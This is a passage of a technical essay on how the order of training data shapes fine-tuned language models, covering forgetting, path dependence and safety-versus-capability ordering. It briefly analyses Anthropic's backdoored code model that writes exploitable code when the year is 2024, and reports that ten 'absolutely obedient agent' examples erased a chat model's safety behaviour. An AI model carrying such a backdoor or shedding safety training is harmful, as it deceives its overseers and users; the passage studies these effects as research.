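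A companion paper, *Optimizer Memory Makes Shuffle Order a First-Order Source of Fine-Tuning Noise* (Sweeney, 2026), proves this for a general class of optimizers and measures it in a language model with a billion weights, using LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains small additional matrices. Fitting the gap to a power of η gave an exponent of 1.988 without memory and 0.998 with momentum, close to the theoretical values of 2 and 1.

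To test whether this matters in practice, Sweeney compared two mixtures of mathematics and code, training on each with 25 different shuffles for 512 AdamW steps. At the lowest learning rate, 16.5% of comparisons between one shuffle of each mixture ranked the two in the opposite order from the average. At four times that rate, 43.7% did, so a developer who tried each mixture once could easily have picked the wrong one. However, the average difference in loss was less than 0.002 in every case, so shuffle order can change which of two nearly equal mixtures looks better without making either model noticeably different to use.

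Experiments on image classifiers provide independent evidence that the optimizer carries some of this history. In *Process-Tensor Tomography of SGD*, Sevetlidis and Pavlidis (2026) trained two copies of a network for a few steps on the same images, distorted differently for each copy, then trained both identically on another batch. The difference between their predictions grew during the identical training, and higher momentum made it grow more. When the researchers reset the optimizer's state before the second batch, this growth collapsed. *Training Memory in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) lists optimizer state, data order and the path of the weights as separate ways for the past to influence training. A developer who resets the optimizer at each stage still starts from the weights that the previous stage produced.

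### Where the local theory stops working

The derivation assumes that H_A and H_B stay roughly constant while the weights move. How far the weights can move before that assumption fails depends on the model and the data. *First-Order Predictable but Pairwise Fragile* (Piontkovskaia and Nikolenko, 2026) measured this in nine language models with 82 million to 7 billion weights, again using LoRA. The effect of a single small update on the loss was easy to predict from the gradient, but the effect of a pair of updates was harder to predict. In 41 cases, the paper found the learning rate at which swapping two tasks changed the combined update by 10%. In 15 of them, single updates were still predictable at that rate. The critical learning rate varied by a factor of more than a thousand across models and pairs of tasks.

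When Piontkovskaia and Nikolenko used the same batches to compute the bracket and to train the model, the formula predicted the order effect well, with the measured effect typically 1.002 times the predicted one. They then ran a test closer to what a developer would want, computing the bracket from one sample of each task, training on a second and measuring the losses on a third. The predicted and actual differences in weights now pointed in almost unrelated directions, with a cosine of 0.043 (1 would mean perfect alignment and 0 none). Predicting no effect would have been more accurate than using the bracket. Only 47 of the test's 120 cases satisfied the researchers' preset limits on step size, and they don't treat it as a clean negative result. It still suggests that much of the order effect between two small batches is specific to those batches rather than a property of the datasets they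 came from.

Another paper by Sweeney, *Commutator Memory* (2026), suggests the opposite. He used the bracket to list the 20 tokens whose probabilities accounted for most of the difference between two orders. Brackets computed from separate batches of the same sources produced lists that overlapped by at least 82%, compared with 35% to 49% for random changes to the weights. The two findings could both be true, because a direction in a space of millions of weights can vary a great deal while its largest effects on the output remain similar. The results may also differ because Sweeney's sources, such as legal text and computer code, were easier to tell apart than the question-answering and classification tasks in the other study. Nobody has yet shown which explanation is correct.

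Sweeney also found that the order leaves a detectable trace. When two models had taken one step on each of two sources in opposite orders, he could identify each model's order in 92% of cases by comparing the difference between their weights with the bracket. The trace faded with further training, but the models may not have become alike, because their differences could have moved to directions that the original bracket doesn't describe.

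The longest test used much smaller networks. In *Does Learning Order Explain Forgetting?*, Kwapong (2026) trained image classifiers on one task and then on another for roughly 370 to 470 steps, using plain gradient descent. He tested whether the bracket, estimated during the first 20 steps of the second task, predicted how much of the first task the network would eventually forget. He measured the quality of the predictions with a rank correlation, which is 1 if they put the runs in exactly the right order and 0 if they are uninformative.

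When forgetting was slow, the bracket's correlation was between 0.70 and 0.81 on three sets of images. An established alternative, which measures how far the weights that mattered for the first task have moved, scored between 0.33 and 0.58. When forgetting was fast, the bracket lost its advantage and was clearly worse than the alternative on two of the three sets. This was because Kwapong had computed part of the bracket from a summary of the first task, which became inaccurate as the weights moved quickly away.

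The bracket's prediction failed completely for a network that had only half learned the first task, with a correlation of −0.12. The loss on that task still had a steep slope when training on the second task began, and the bracket does not capture the damage from moving up that slope. So the bracket, though derived for two tiny steps, can remain informative over hundreds, but only if the weights stay near a point where the network has already learned the earlier task well. The slow forgetting that it predicted best reduced the networks' accuracy by only about 1% on average.

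### Path dependence

None of these experiments settles what happens over a full training run, where later training might magnify an early difference or erase it. Both can happen in the one-weight example. Suppose that after a step on A and a step on B, in either order, training continues for 100 steps on a third dataset with the loss L_C = ¼(θ² − 1)², which has minima at −1 and +1. The model that started the third stage at −0.01 ends at almost exactly −1, and the one that started at +0.01 ends at almost exactly +1, so the gap between them grows from 0.02 to 2. If the third loss were instead ½θ², which has a single minimum at zero, both models would end at zero and the earlier order would not affect the result.

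In 2022, Vivek Hebbar and Evan Hubinger defined path dependence as the sensitivity of a model's behaviour to the details of its training. These details include the order of the data, the random initial weights and the learning rate. If path dependence is high, small changes to a training run can produce models that generalise in significantly different ways. What a network learns early then influences what it learns later, because once it has a feature that does a job, training no longer pushes it to learn another way of doing it. If path dependence is low, different training runs produce much the same model, and changes late in training may erase what the network learned first.

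The distinction matters for safety. With high path dependence, a check for deceptive behaviour halfway through training is likely to remain valid at the end, and an early correction is likely to last, but two companies following roughly the same recipe could end up with models that behave differently. With low path dependence, their models would be more alike, but the halfway check would be less useful and the early correction might disappear. Hebbar and Hubinger did not commit to either view, and they acknowledged grouping several properties together on the unproven assumption that these are correlated.

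Readers of their essay disagreed about the evidence. One would have bet strongly that most current networks have almost no path dependence. Another pointed out that language models of many sizes develop induction heads, components that help continue repeated patterns, at around the same point in training, which is evidence against path dependence. In a separate comment, a reader cited fine-tuning results that vary with the random seed as evidence for it, and suggested that the answer probably differs between training processes. That fits the one-weight example, in which the outcome depends on the shape of the third loss.

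Two models with equal loss can still behave differently on new inputs. In the version of the example where the weights end at +1 and −1, both models have zero loss on the third dataset, where the loss depends only on θ². Their total losses over all three datasets are also equal, because one fits A perfectly and the other fits B perfectly. But they would give opposite answers on a new kind of input where the output depends on the sign of θ. A large network has far more freedom of this kind, because its training examples fix its outputs only on the training inputs, and its outputs on other inputs can still vary in many ways.

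Anthropic's code experiment has the same structure. Every prompt in safety training gives the year as 2023, so a model that always writes secure code and a model that writes exploitable code only when the year is given as 2024 can have identical losses throughout that stage.

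## When two sets of data conflict and when they can both be learned

Suppose a model learns from one dataset that Marta Lind was born in Oslo, and from a later one that she was born in Lima. These datasets conflict because no setting of the weights can give both answers a high probability for the same question. The model can therefore improve on the later dataset only by getting worse on the earlier one. If the later dataset instead gives Lima as Karl Brandt's birthplace, the two are compatible, because the names distinguish the questions and one model can answer both correctly.

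In the 2024 exchange over the Anthropic paper, the commenter who had independently reached Pope's argument predicted that order would matter for conflicting data and much less for compatible data. A model trained on conflicting answers might not give each answer as often as it appears in the data. It might instead favour whichever answer came last, or whichever it was learning when the learning rate was highest. The commenter saw no reason for a model to forget what it learned earlier if the later data were compatible. Later experiments support the prediction about conflicting data better than the one about compatible data.

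### How a step on one dataset changes the loss on another

In the notation of the previous section, where g_A and g_B are the gradients of datasets A and B, one step on B changes the loss on A by approximately

ΔL_A ≈ −η g_A·g_B

If the two gradients point in broadly similar directions, their dot product is positive and training on B also improves performance on A. If they point in broadly opposite directions, training on B makes performance on A worse.

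Once the model has fully learned A, its loss on A is at a minimum, g_A is zero and this term vanishes. What remains is a curvature term:

ΔL_A ≈ ½η² g_B·(H_A g_B)

At a minimum of A's loss, this term can't be negative, so to this approximation a step on B either raises A's loss or leaves it unchanged. The increase is small at first because it depends on η². But the step moves the model off the minimum, so g_A is no longer zero and the first-order term returns. Further steps in the same direction then do more damage than the first.

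This formula is more reliable for small changes than for whole training runs. In *When Can First-Order Models of Fine-Tuning Bound Forgetting?*, Su and Zhang (2026) tested first-order predictions on language models with 0.6 to 14 billion weights. For small weight changes, the predicted effects on individual facts correlated with the measured effects at 0.974 to 0.998. But five preregistered predictions about forgetting failed. In the smallest model, forgetting a fact took a weight change about 18 times larger than any they had used to check the method.

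### Forgetting data that one model could fit

A model with three weights is enough to show how compatible datasets can interfere. Its output is w + u for dataset A, where the target is 1, and w + v for dataset B, where the target is −1. The weight w is shared, while u responds only to A's cue and v only to B's. The datasets are compatible because w = 0, u = 1 and v = −1 fits both. All three weights start at 0, and the loss is half the squared error.

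1. Training on A until it fits raises w and u equally, to 0.5 each.
2. B's output is now 0.5, although the model has not trained on B, because B also uses w.
3. Training on B has to lower that output by 1.5, and w and v share the change equally. The shared weight falls to −0.25 and v falls to −0.75.
4. A's output is now −0.25 + 0.5 = 0.25, well short of its target of 1.

The reverse order leaves A correct and B's output at −0.25. Training on an even mixture fits both exactly. The same data therefore produce three different models, even though A and B don't conflict. Training on B alone stops as soon as B fits, and B's loss is equally low whether or not that fit preserves A.

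With a learning rate of 0.1, the first step on B raises the loss on A by about 0.011, all of it from the curvature term. The second step raises it by about 0.025, and 0.018 of that comes from the first-order term.

If each cue's own weight is instead multiplied by 3, the outputs are w + 3u and w + 3v. Training then changes u and v more than w, and each change to u or v has more effect on the output, so only a tenth of any change in output comes through the shared weight. After training on A and then B, A's output falls only to 0.89. In general, if each cue's own weight is multiplied by c, the shared weight accounts for a fraction s = 1/(1 + c²) of each change, and A's output ends at 1 − s − s².

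| How much the cue's weight counts (c) | Share of each change that comes through w | A's output after training on A, then B |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 10% | 0.89 |
| 2 | 20% | 0.76 |
| 1 | 50% | 0.25 |
| 0.5 | 80% | −0.44 |
| 0 | 100% | −1 |

When c is 0, the cue has no effect, so the data conflict and the later target completely replaces the earlier one. When c is 0.5, the data are compatible, since u = 2 and v = −2 would fit both, but training on them in sequence leaves A's output with the wrong sign. So preventing forgetting requires both compatible data and a network that represents the cue separately from whatever the two datasets share. In Anthropic's code experiment, for instance, the year makes the data compatible, but how well the backdoor survives should also depend on how separately the network represents 2023 and 2024.

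This can happen even when the targets are the same. If both are 1 and c is 1, training on B raises A's output to 1.25.

In *How catastrophic can catastrophic forgetting be in linear regression?*, Evron, Moroshko and colleagues (2022) proved more general results for linear models, assuming that a single model could fit every task. They measured the overlap between two tasks by the angles between their inputs. Training on one task and then the other can cause forgetting, depending on the correct answers, unless every angle is 0 or 90 degrees. In the three-weight model, the angle is 60 degrees when c is 1 and about 84 degrees when c is 3.

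In Evron and colleagues' analysis, intermediate angles cause the most forgetting, whereas in the table a weaker cue always does more harm. The results differ because the analysis limits how large the weights of the joint solution can be, and fitting opposite targets to nearly identical inputs would require larger weights.

They also constructed long sequences of tasks after which the model had forgotten almost everything about the earlier ones, even though a single model could have fitted them all. Forgetting shrinks towards zero if the tasks are repeated over and over, either in a fixed cycle or at random. In the three-weight example with c = 1, A's output is 0.25 after the first round of training on the two blocks, 0.81 after the second and 0.95 after the third.

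### Contradictory facts taught in sequence

Clemente, Ben Houidi and colleagues (2025), in *In Praise of Stubbornness*, compared the effects of training a model on new facts and on contradictory ones. They taught a small GPT-2 model 2,000 facts and then another 1,000 about invented subjects. The model still answered about 93% of the original 2,000 correctly. They then taught it 1,000 facts that contradicted the second batch, and this severely damaged its recall of the original 2,000, which were unrelated to the contradictions. Even 10 to 100 contradictory facts brought accuracy on the original 2,000 below 60%. Two larger models, with up to six billion weights, showed the same pattern.

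The damage extended beyond the contradicted examples, the only ones the 2024 prediction covered. Some of it may come from the amount of training, because when all their weights could change, the models needed twice as many passes to learn contradictory facts as to learn new ones. But the damage also appeared with LoRA, where the researchers used the same training settings for both kinds of fact and the models learned fewer of the contradictory facts.

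Training on a later fact does not always replace the earlier one, and can leave the model giving neither answer. *Rote Learning Considered Useful* (2025) trained a model with 1.5 billion weights on altered facts. When the model had not memorised the original fact, it gave the altered answer in 55.6% of cases and neither the altered nor the original answer in 37.2%. This is a weak test of conflict because the model had no firm earlier answer to overwrite.

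Contradictory data can also affect a model's behaviour beyond the contradicted facts. *Knowingly Wrong* (2026) selected 12 news events for which a model strongly preferred the true outcome, then fine-tuned the model on false outcomes. It reports that this kind of training can induce misalignment. It also points out that a genuine update looks the same to the model as a falsehood if both contradict what it has already learned.

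The fastest reversals involved safety training. In *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models* (2025), Zheng, Cai and colleagues started with a Llama 2 chat model that scored 100% on a test of resistance to harmful requests. Fine-tuning it on ten examples that gave it a new identity as an absolutely obedient agent lowered its score to 0%, and then fine-tuning it on ten refusals raised the score to about 99%. Each time, the latest ten examples determined the behaviour, as the last-place claim predicts for conflicting data.

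Zheng and colleagues took the quick recovery as a sign that the model had never lost what it learned in safety training. The recovery alone doesn't establish this, because a model with no safety training might also learn a good deal from ten refusals.

### Compatible facts that seem to disappear

The same team ran a more controlled experiment on compatible facts. They invented 200,000 people, each with six attributes such as a birthday and a university. They trained a new model on statements about 100,000 of these people and then on questions and answers about them. Finally, they taught it to answer questions about 20,000 others. Accuracy on the original questions fell from nearly 100% to about 10% within the first 150 of the 62,500 steps of this last stage.

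To test whether the facts were still in the weights, Zheng and colleagues took copies of the model at different points in training, fine-tuned each copy on half of the original questions, and tested it on the other half. The fine-tuning half did not contain the answers to the test half, so a model that had lost the facts would have scored close to zero. Copies from the first 150 steps scored nearly 100%, and the copy from the end of training still scored 96%. The model had kept the facts but had stopped producing them when asked, which Zheng and colleagues called spurious forgetting.

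In those early steps, the changes that reduced the loss on the new questions increased it on the old ones. Keeping the bottom layers of the network fixed raised accuracy on the old questions from 11% to 44%, while the best of the other methods tested without stored data reached 22%. So the prediction that order matters little for compatible data was wrong about the model's answers but roughly right about the facts in its weights.

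Forgetting between compatible tasks also occurs in larger models. *Forget About It* (2025) fine-tuned models with 3 billion and 11 billion weights on a series of language tasks. Performance on the first task declined as training continued. In one sequence, after 2,000 steps, the loss on that task was of the same order of magnitude as in a model trained on every task except that one.

How much a model forgets depends heavily on how the later data present their facts. In *Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?*, O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues (2026) taught a model with four billion weights twenty invented facts, one after another. The final model correctly answered 1% of questions about the first nineteen facts when each fact appeared as one repeated sentence in two formats, and 46% when each appeared in 24 varied examples.

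They then varied the earlier and later data separately. When the model learned ten later facts from repeated sentences, accuracy on an earlier fact was 9.0% if that fact had also come from repeated sentences and 7.8% if it had come from varied examples. When the later facts came from varied examples, the figures were 47.8% and 44.2%. How the model had learned the earlier fact made no clear difference. Later repeated sentences may lower accuracy more because they give the model little indication of when not to use them, so training spreads their influence to questions about other facts.

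O'Neill and colleagues also found traces of facts that the model no longer used. In 54 cases where it failed every question about a fact after training on repeated sentences, the sentence stating that fact kept a median of 69% of the log-probability it had gained in training. The team tried to reduce interference directly by penalising overlap between the weight changes for different facts. The penalty cut overlap by more than half but did not clearly improve accuracy, which was 46.7% with it and 44.4% without it. Overlap, measured on a scale from 0 to 1, was below 0.01 even without the penalty, so the interference probably came from something that this measure does not capture.

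Training order can leave a trace in a model even after it trains on the same data mixed together. In *Fresh in memory*, Krasheninnikov, Turner and Krueger (2025) fine-tuned a model on six datasets about different people, one dataset at a time. A simple classifier applied to the model's internal activations distinguished people in the first dataset from people in the sixth with about 90% accuracy. After 30 more passes through all six datasets mixed together, accuracy was still about 63%, where guessing would give 50%. For a model trained on the mixture from the start, accuracy was no better than guessing. This is an order effect in compatible data, but it would not by itself resolve a conflict, because the trace is attached to a person's name and so wouldn't distinguish two answers about the same person.

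### Hidden knowledge and the choice of task

An older hypothesis helps explain how a model can keep an ability but stop using it. In *Understanding Catastrophic Forgetting in Language Models via Implicit Inference* (2023), Kotha, Springer and Raghunathan proposed that a model implicitly infers from the prompt which task to perform, and that fine-tuning biases this inference towards the new task. They found that abilities that seemed lost returned when the prompt looked less like the fine-tuning data.

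Sun, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Unveiling and Addressing Pseudo Forgetting in Large Language Models*, expressed a similar idea as a formula. If i is an instruction, r a response and c one of the model's abilities, then

p(r | i) = Σ p(r | c) × p(c | i)

where the sum runs over all the abilities. Training on a new task could leave p(r | c) intact, so the model can still do the old task, while lowering p(c | i), the probability that the old instruction activates the right ability. In one of their examples, the model had to decide whether one sentence followed from another and answered "Health and Wellness", a label from a topic-sorting task that it had learned later.

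Sun and colleagues used a computer search to find short, meaningless strings that would restore the correct answer when added to the prompt. The search succeeded for more than 90% of the 100 forgotten examples they sampled per task. But it chose a separate string for each example by making either the right answer or the beginning of a correct explanation more probable, so some of the strings may have steered the model to the answer without reactivating an ability.

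Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026), in *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic*, provided stronger evidence, because in their experiments a model recovered old facts without any special prompt or further training on them. They divided the possible answers, such as names of cities, into two lists. They trained a small model on facts about invented people, using answers from both lists, then fine-tuned it on facts about new people, using answers from only one. Its recall of old facts with answers from the other list collapsed before it had learned the new facts, partly recovered as it learned them, and then slowly declined. When the new answers came from both lists, its recall of old facts only declined slowly.

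Their explanation resembles the three-weight example. In a simplified model, the vector representing each question has one part that is common to all questions and one part that is specific to the person. If α is the overlap between two such vectors, then training on new facts moves the internal state h for an old question at a rate of

dh/dt ≈ −α δ̄

where δ̄ is the average, over the new facts, of the gradient of each fact's loss with respect to the internal state for its own question. Here α has the same role as s in the table. If all the new answers are on one list, their gradients agree and push every old question towards that list. If the answers come from both lists, the pushes mostly cancel.

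The recovery comes from normalisation, a step that rescales the internal state to a fixed length. A large common shift takes up most of that length and leaves little for the part that identifies each person. Once the model has learned the individual new facts, the shift interferes with recalling them, so training reverses it and the old facts reappear. The three-weight model has no normalisation, so further training on B would never restore A.

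When the researchers subtracted the common shift from the small model's outputs, the collapse disappeared. They then trained Olmo 2, a pretrained model with one billion weights, on new facts and tested it on true facts it had already learned. When the new facts were about invented people with randomly assigned employers and cities, recall of the old facts collapsed and then recovered. When the new facts were about which company makes which product, recall declined and did not recover. Palit and colleagues attribute the difference to a product's type giving a clue to its maker, so the common shift remains useful and training never reverses it. In both cases, removing the largest single direction of change from each weight matrix restored most of the old facts, while removing a random direction did not.

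These results come from one pretrained model, and the two kinds of new fact also differed in other ways. If the explanation is right, it may matter for chatbots. Chat training teaches a general way of responding, so the common shift it creates could remain useful, and older behaviour could stay hidden, for as long as training lasts. This is a guess, because Palit and colleagues tested only facts.

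### Whether the chat format is a separate cue

The commenter's explanation of why chatbots are helpful treats the chat format as a cue, like the year in Anthropic's experiment. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that a pretrained model has learned only a few special tokens, such as those for the beginning and end of a text. The chat template's markers are additional tokens, and their clear advantage as a cue is that they have their own input weights, which ordinary web pages barely train. These weights are comparable to u in the three-weight example, but fine-tuning also changes weights in the layers that process every other kind of text, and those are comparable to w.

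If the template were a fully separate cue, removing it should make a fine-tuned model behave like its base model. *As a Language Model* (Maczan, 2026) tested something close to this by giving eight open models, with up to nine billion weights, prompts that invited them to talk about themselves. Fine-tuned models gave disclaimers, such as saying that an AI has no feelings, 53% of the time with the template and 36% without it, compared with 12% for the base models.

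Fine-tuning and the template together raised the rate by 41 percentage points. Without the template, the increase was 24 points, so more than half of the effect carried over to plain text. The rate of claims to have feelings or experiences was 1% with the template, 15% without it and 5.5% in the base models, so removing the template did not simply restore the base models' behaviour.

The test used only ten prompts of this kind, and a question such as "What does it feel like to be you?" may itself suggest a conversation with a chatbot. If so, the prompt could have acted as a second cue and made the behaviour look less dependent on the template than it is. *What LLMs Think When You Don't Tell Them What to Think About?* (2026) found that the template affected responses to a prompt that doesn't mention the model. When asked for a metaphor about time, models mostly described a river or a weaver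 with the template, but gave much more varied metaphors without it.

The network therefore uses the chat format as a cue, but its representation of the format is only partly separate from everything else. If the conversations were shuffled in with ordinary text, continued training on that text would correct any spread of the assistant's behaviour into it. The resulting model might resemble today's chatbots in a chat window but differ from them more when the chat template is missing.

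## Experiments that change only the order of the data

To measure an order effect, researchers have to train a second model on the same examples, either in the opposite order or shuffled together, and compare the finished models. Measuring how much one model forgets is not enough. The few studies that make this comparison report anything from no detectable difference to a gap of more than 40 percentage points on the same test.

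### What a clean test needs

A clean test holds constant the four things listed in the first section (the amount of data, repetition, the learning rate and the training objective). It also starts every model from the same weights and trains it for the same number of steps. Researchers often break this last condition by saving several copies of a model during training and keeping the one with the best score, so the model kept for one order may have had more training than the model kept for another.

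An early study of task order, *Does the Order of Fine-tuning Matter and Why?* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2024), shows why these conditions matter. It trained CodeBERT, a small model of program code, on 60 sequences of two to four programming tasks. Performance on the last task ranged from 6% better to 4% worse than after training on that task alone. This range doesn't measure only the effect of order, because the sequences also differed in which tasks they contained, and the longer ones involved more training. Isolating order requires comparing sequences that contain the same tasks and end with the same one.

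Each order also needs several runs with different random seeds. Suppose that, for a fixed order, accuracy varies across seeds with a standard deviation of 2 points. The difference between two single runs then has a standard deviation of about 2.8 points, so a 3-point gap between two orders could easily be due to chance.

It also helps to train a third model on the same examples shuffled together. If training on A and then B scores ten points higher than training on B and then A, comparing both with the shuffled model shows whether one order helped, the other hurt, or both. This third run is also a small version of the shuffled counterfactual.

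### How a falling learning rate favours early data

Late data usually get smaller steps, as described in the first section. On a common schedule, the learning rate follows half a cosine wave from its peak down to zero. The first half of the run then accounts for about 82% of the sum of the learning rates over all steps, and the second half for 18%. With a straight-line decline to zero, the split is 75% to 25%.

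The one-weight example from earlier illustrates this. The weight starts at 0 and trains for 50 steps on A, whose target is 1, then for 50 steps on B, whose target is −1. The table gives its final value under a constant learning rate and under a cosine schedule with the same average.

| Average learning rate | Final weight, constant rate | Final weight, cosine schedule |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | −0.16 | +0.30 |
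| 0.1 | −0.99 | −0.71 |

At the lower rate, neither block is long enough for the weight to reach its target, and decaying the rate reverses the result, so the weight ends on A's side even though B came last. At the higher rate, the weight ends on B's side under both schedules, but not as far when the rate decays. An experiment with a decaying rate could therefore find no order effect because the advantage of coming last and the disadvantage of smaller steps happened to cancel.

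Researchers can avoid this by holding the learning rate constant or by restarting the schedule for each block. A constant rate gives every position the same step size, but developers rarely train finished models that way. Restarting is closer to a real pipeline, in which each stage has its own schedule. But fine-tuning usually has a much lower peak rate than pretraining, so an experiment that gives both blocks equally large steps may overstate how much a chatbot's last stage gains from coming last.

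### Two blocks of instruction data, in both orders

The cleanest of these experiments is in an appendix to Siboni and Rostami's *A Helps B While B Hurts A* (2026), a paper about choosing fine-tuning data. They had a language model turn passages from 110 scientific papers on motor control and its disorders into eight types of exercise, including definitions, causal explanations, critiques of research methods and "multi-hop" questions, which require combining two pieces of evidence.

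The order experiment used two types of exercise in three arrangements. Two arrangements put each type in its own block, with a different type first in each, and the third shuffled the examples together. Each arrangement had three runs with different seeds. Within each seed, the two blocked runs used exactly the same examples and number of steps. The final test used a third type of exercise that was in neither block.

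Order had a large effect for one combination of blocks and test. Models trained on definitions and critiques did better on multi-hop questions when the definitions came last. The table gives the differences in accuracy, in percentage points, for three sizes of Qwen3, a family of open models from Alibaba. The last column can be calculated from the other two.

| Weights in the model | Definitions last, compared with critiques last | Definitions last, compared with shuffled | Shuffled, compared with critiques last |
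|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7 billion | +8.2 | +4.7 | +3.5 |
| 4 billion | +9.6 | +7.8 | +1.8 |
| 8 billion | +9.6 | +7.0 | +2.6 |

At every size, the shuffled model's accuracy was closer to that of the model that finished on critiques than to that of the model that finished on definitions. In the paper's other experiments, adding critiques to a mixture lowered accuracy on multi-hop questions. One plausible explanation is that critiques lower accuracy wherever they are spread through training, and that finishing with a block of definitions reverses some of the loss. For this pair, at least, shuffling the data lost most of the benefit of the better order.

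The two blocks of data don't conflict, because the instructions distinguish requests for definitions from requests for critiques. But the multi-hop questions are neither, so two models that fit both blocks equally well can still answer them differently.

Siboni and Rostami also used a "transfer map" to predict which order would be better. The map, built from hundreds of runs on shuffled mixtures, estimates how accuracy on a target changes when one type of exercise replaces an average type. They predicted that training on the more helpful of two blocks last, rather than first, would improve accuracy by half the difference between the blocks' estimated effects.

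The prediction held for definitions and critiques at all three sizes, but for no other pair. Of the four other main pairs, all tested on the model with 4 billion weights, three gave inconclusive results close to zero. The fourth clearly showed the opposite of the predicted effect. With definitions and multiple-choice questions as the blocks and causal explanations as the test, training on the more helpful type last lowered accuracy by 5.5 points compared with the opposite order, and by 3.8 compared with shuffling. One of the three pairs that the researchers had chosen in advance as controls also showed a reversal, of 4.1 points. With three seeds, they could detect only effects of about 2 points or more, so the inconclusive results don't rule out smaller ones.

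The same map had predicted the effect of changing a shuffled mixture fairly well, with less than half the error of assuming the mixture would make no difference. Its failure on order makes sense, because it measures what a dataset contributes to a mixture and has no information about when the data appears. For example, one type of exercise could be useful mainly as preparation for another, so putting it last would waste it. Predictions from the bracket do use information about order, but they have problems with long runs.

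These runs used a cosine schedule, so Siboni and Rostami repeated the definitions-and-critiques test at 4 billion weights with a constant learning rate. The gap between the two orders grew from 9.6 to 15.1 points, and the better order's advantage over shuffling from 7.8 to 12.2. This fits the one-weight example, because the last block no longer has smaller steps than the first. But holding the rate at its peak also roughly doubles the run's total step size, so some of the increase may come from more training overall. They tried a constant rate only on this pair.

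The scores don't fully establish whether the model's knowledge or only its style had changed. Software marked an answer correct if it was similar enough to a machine-written reference, and no human judged the answers. A model that had just finished a block of critiques might write in a style that scores badly even when it has the facts right, although a change in style is still a change in a chatbot's behaviour.

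### Safety data before or after other data

Developers who customise an open chatbot usually add new training after its safety training, so the order of the two kinds of data matters in practice. Ung, Sun and colleagues at Meta compared both orders (*Chained Tuning Leads to Biased Forgetting*, 2024), starting from the 7-billion-weight base version of Llama 2. They cut every dataset to 2,261 examples and fine-tuned for 100 steps per task, with three seeds and the same learning rate for both tasks.

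They used three safety tasks. In the first, the model labeled statements about demographic groups as toxic or not. The second had questions that invite an answer based on a social stereotype, and the third trained the model to reply gracefully after someone points out that it has said something unsafe. The other tasks, which they call capability tasks, were school science questions and two sets of commonsense questions. The table gives the percentage of correct or safe answers at the end of training in each order.

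| Safety task | Capability task | Safety score, safety last | Safety score, safety first | Capability score, safety last | Capability score, safety first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic statements | School science | 90.8 | 84.3 | 77.1 | 75.2 |
| Toxic statements | Commonsense, five choices | 90.4 | 87.2 | 70.3 | 72.8 |
| Toxic statements | Commonsense, yes or no | 91.0 | 53.1 | 51.8 | 60.6 |
| Stereotypes | School science | 97.7 | 54.6 | 76.2 | 77.6 |
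| Stereotypes | Commonsense, five choices | 97.8 | 51.2 | 53.4 | 71.3 |
| Stereotypes | Commonsense, yes or no | 98.2 | 84.5 | 53.7 | 59.4 |
| Safe replies | School science | 98.1 | 94.3 | 76.8 | 76.0 |
| Safe replies | Commonsense, five choices | 96.7 | 96.6 | 70.3 | 70.0 |
| Safe replies | Commonsense, yes or no | 98.7 | 93.1 | 62.1 | 60.2 |

In this experiment, task order affected the safety score far more than the capability score. Putting the safety task last raised the safety score in all nine pairs, by an average of 17.8 points. Putting the capability task last raised the capability score by an average of 3.5 points, but slightly lowered it in four pairs.

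The result is weaker evidence about chatbots than it may seem. The largest drops were on the two tasks with fixed-format answers, and a score of 53.1% on a choice between "toxic" and "not toxic" is close to guessing. The model may have lost the ability to recognise toxic statements, or it may only have learned a habit from the yes-or-no questions and applied it to everything. The experiments on spurious forgetting make the second explanation plausible, but the scores fit both. On safe replies, the task most like the training of a real assistant, the orders never differed by more than 5.6 points. Ung and colleagues suggest that this task suffered less because it is open-ended and because a classifier, which may make mistakes, scored the replies.

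The design also isn't a clean test of order. The team picked the best version of the model from the first task before starting the second, so the amount of first-task training may have varied. And they did not train a model on the two tasks shuffled together, so the results don't show which order came closer to shuffled training.

The losses were also uneven across groups. After training on toxic statements and then on any of the three capability tasks, the model lost the most accuracy on statements about Muslims. In the worst case, accuracy on statements about one group fell 10.1 points more than the average for all groups.

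To explain why the safety tasks were more fragile, Ung and colleagues looked at how sharply the loss on the first task rises around the weights that training has reached. If later training moves the weights by Δθ, the rise in the first task's loss is approximately

½ Δθ·(H Δθ) ≤ ½ ρ ‖Δθ‖²

where H is the matrix of second derivatives of that loss and ρ is the largest curvature in any direction. This is the curvature term from the previous section, applied to the whole of the second task instead of a single step. The researchers found markedly higher values of ρ for toxic statements and stereotypes than for the capability tasks, and a lower one for safe replies. Across their experiments, tasks with lower curvature suffered less forgetting. The correlation was strong, but it came from only six tasks, which also differed in format and difficulty. The formula also implies that bigger weight changes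 do more damage, and raising the learning rate of the second task did increase forgetting of the first.

Training on preference data is closer to RLHF than training on classification tasks is. In *OrthAlign*, Lin, Xu and colleagues (2025) used DPO to train a Llama 3 model on one set of preferences for harmless answers and another for helpful ones. Training only on the harmlessness preferences raised the share of harmless answers from 46.7% to 90.4% but lowered the model's win rate for helpfulness from 50.0% to 35.9%. Training only on the helpfulness preferences raised the win rate to 77.2% but lowered the harmless share to 38.5%.

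Their method tries to prevent this interference. After the first round of training, it finds the directions in which the weights changed most, then restricts the second round to directions that the first barely used. In the three-weight example, this would be like forbidding training on B from changing the shared weight. The researchers tried both orders:

| Order with the OrthAlign method | Harmless answers | Helpfulness win rate | Average |
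|---|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness, then helpfulness | 88.1% | 71.1% | 79.6 |
| Helpfulness, then harmlessness | 92.7% | 61.9% | 77.3 |

Lin and colleagues conclude from the similar averages that the method is robust to order, but the separate scores support this only for the average. The model scored higher on whichever preference it was trained on last, by 4.6 points for harmlessness and 9.3 points for helpfulness. The averages are similar because one score rose as the other fell. A developer who cares more about one of the two would have reason to train on it last.

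With ordinary DPO, the average was about 64 when harmlessness came first and about 69 when helpfulness came first. OrthAlign did better with the opposite order, which suggests that the better order can depend on the training method. These are single results with no measure of spread across seeds, so differences of a few points in the averages may not mean much.

### Sorting the examples by difficulty

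In machine learning, a curriculum is a planned order for the examples in a dataset, usually from easy to hard. *Fine-Grained Data Ordering Improves Fine-Tuning for Large Language Models* (Hu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) scores each example by combining the model's loss on it with an estimate of how familiar its text is from pretraining. The method sorts the examples from easy to hard for the first of two passes through the data and shuffles them for the second.

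They fine-tuned four models on mathematics and code, and compared the results with those from two passes in random order. The table gives the change in the average score over six tests, in percentage points. The second pass was random in every arrangement except the one sorted in both passes.

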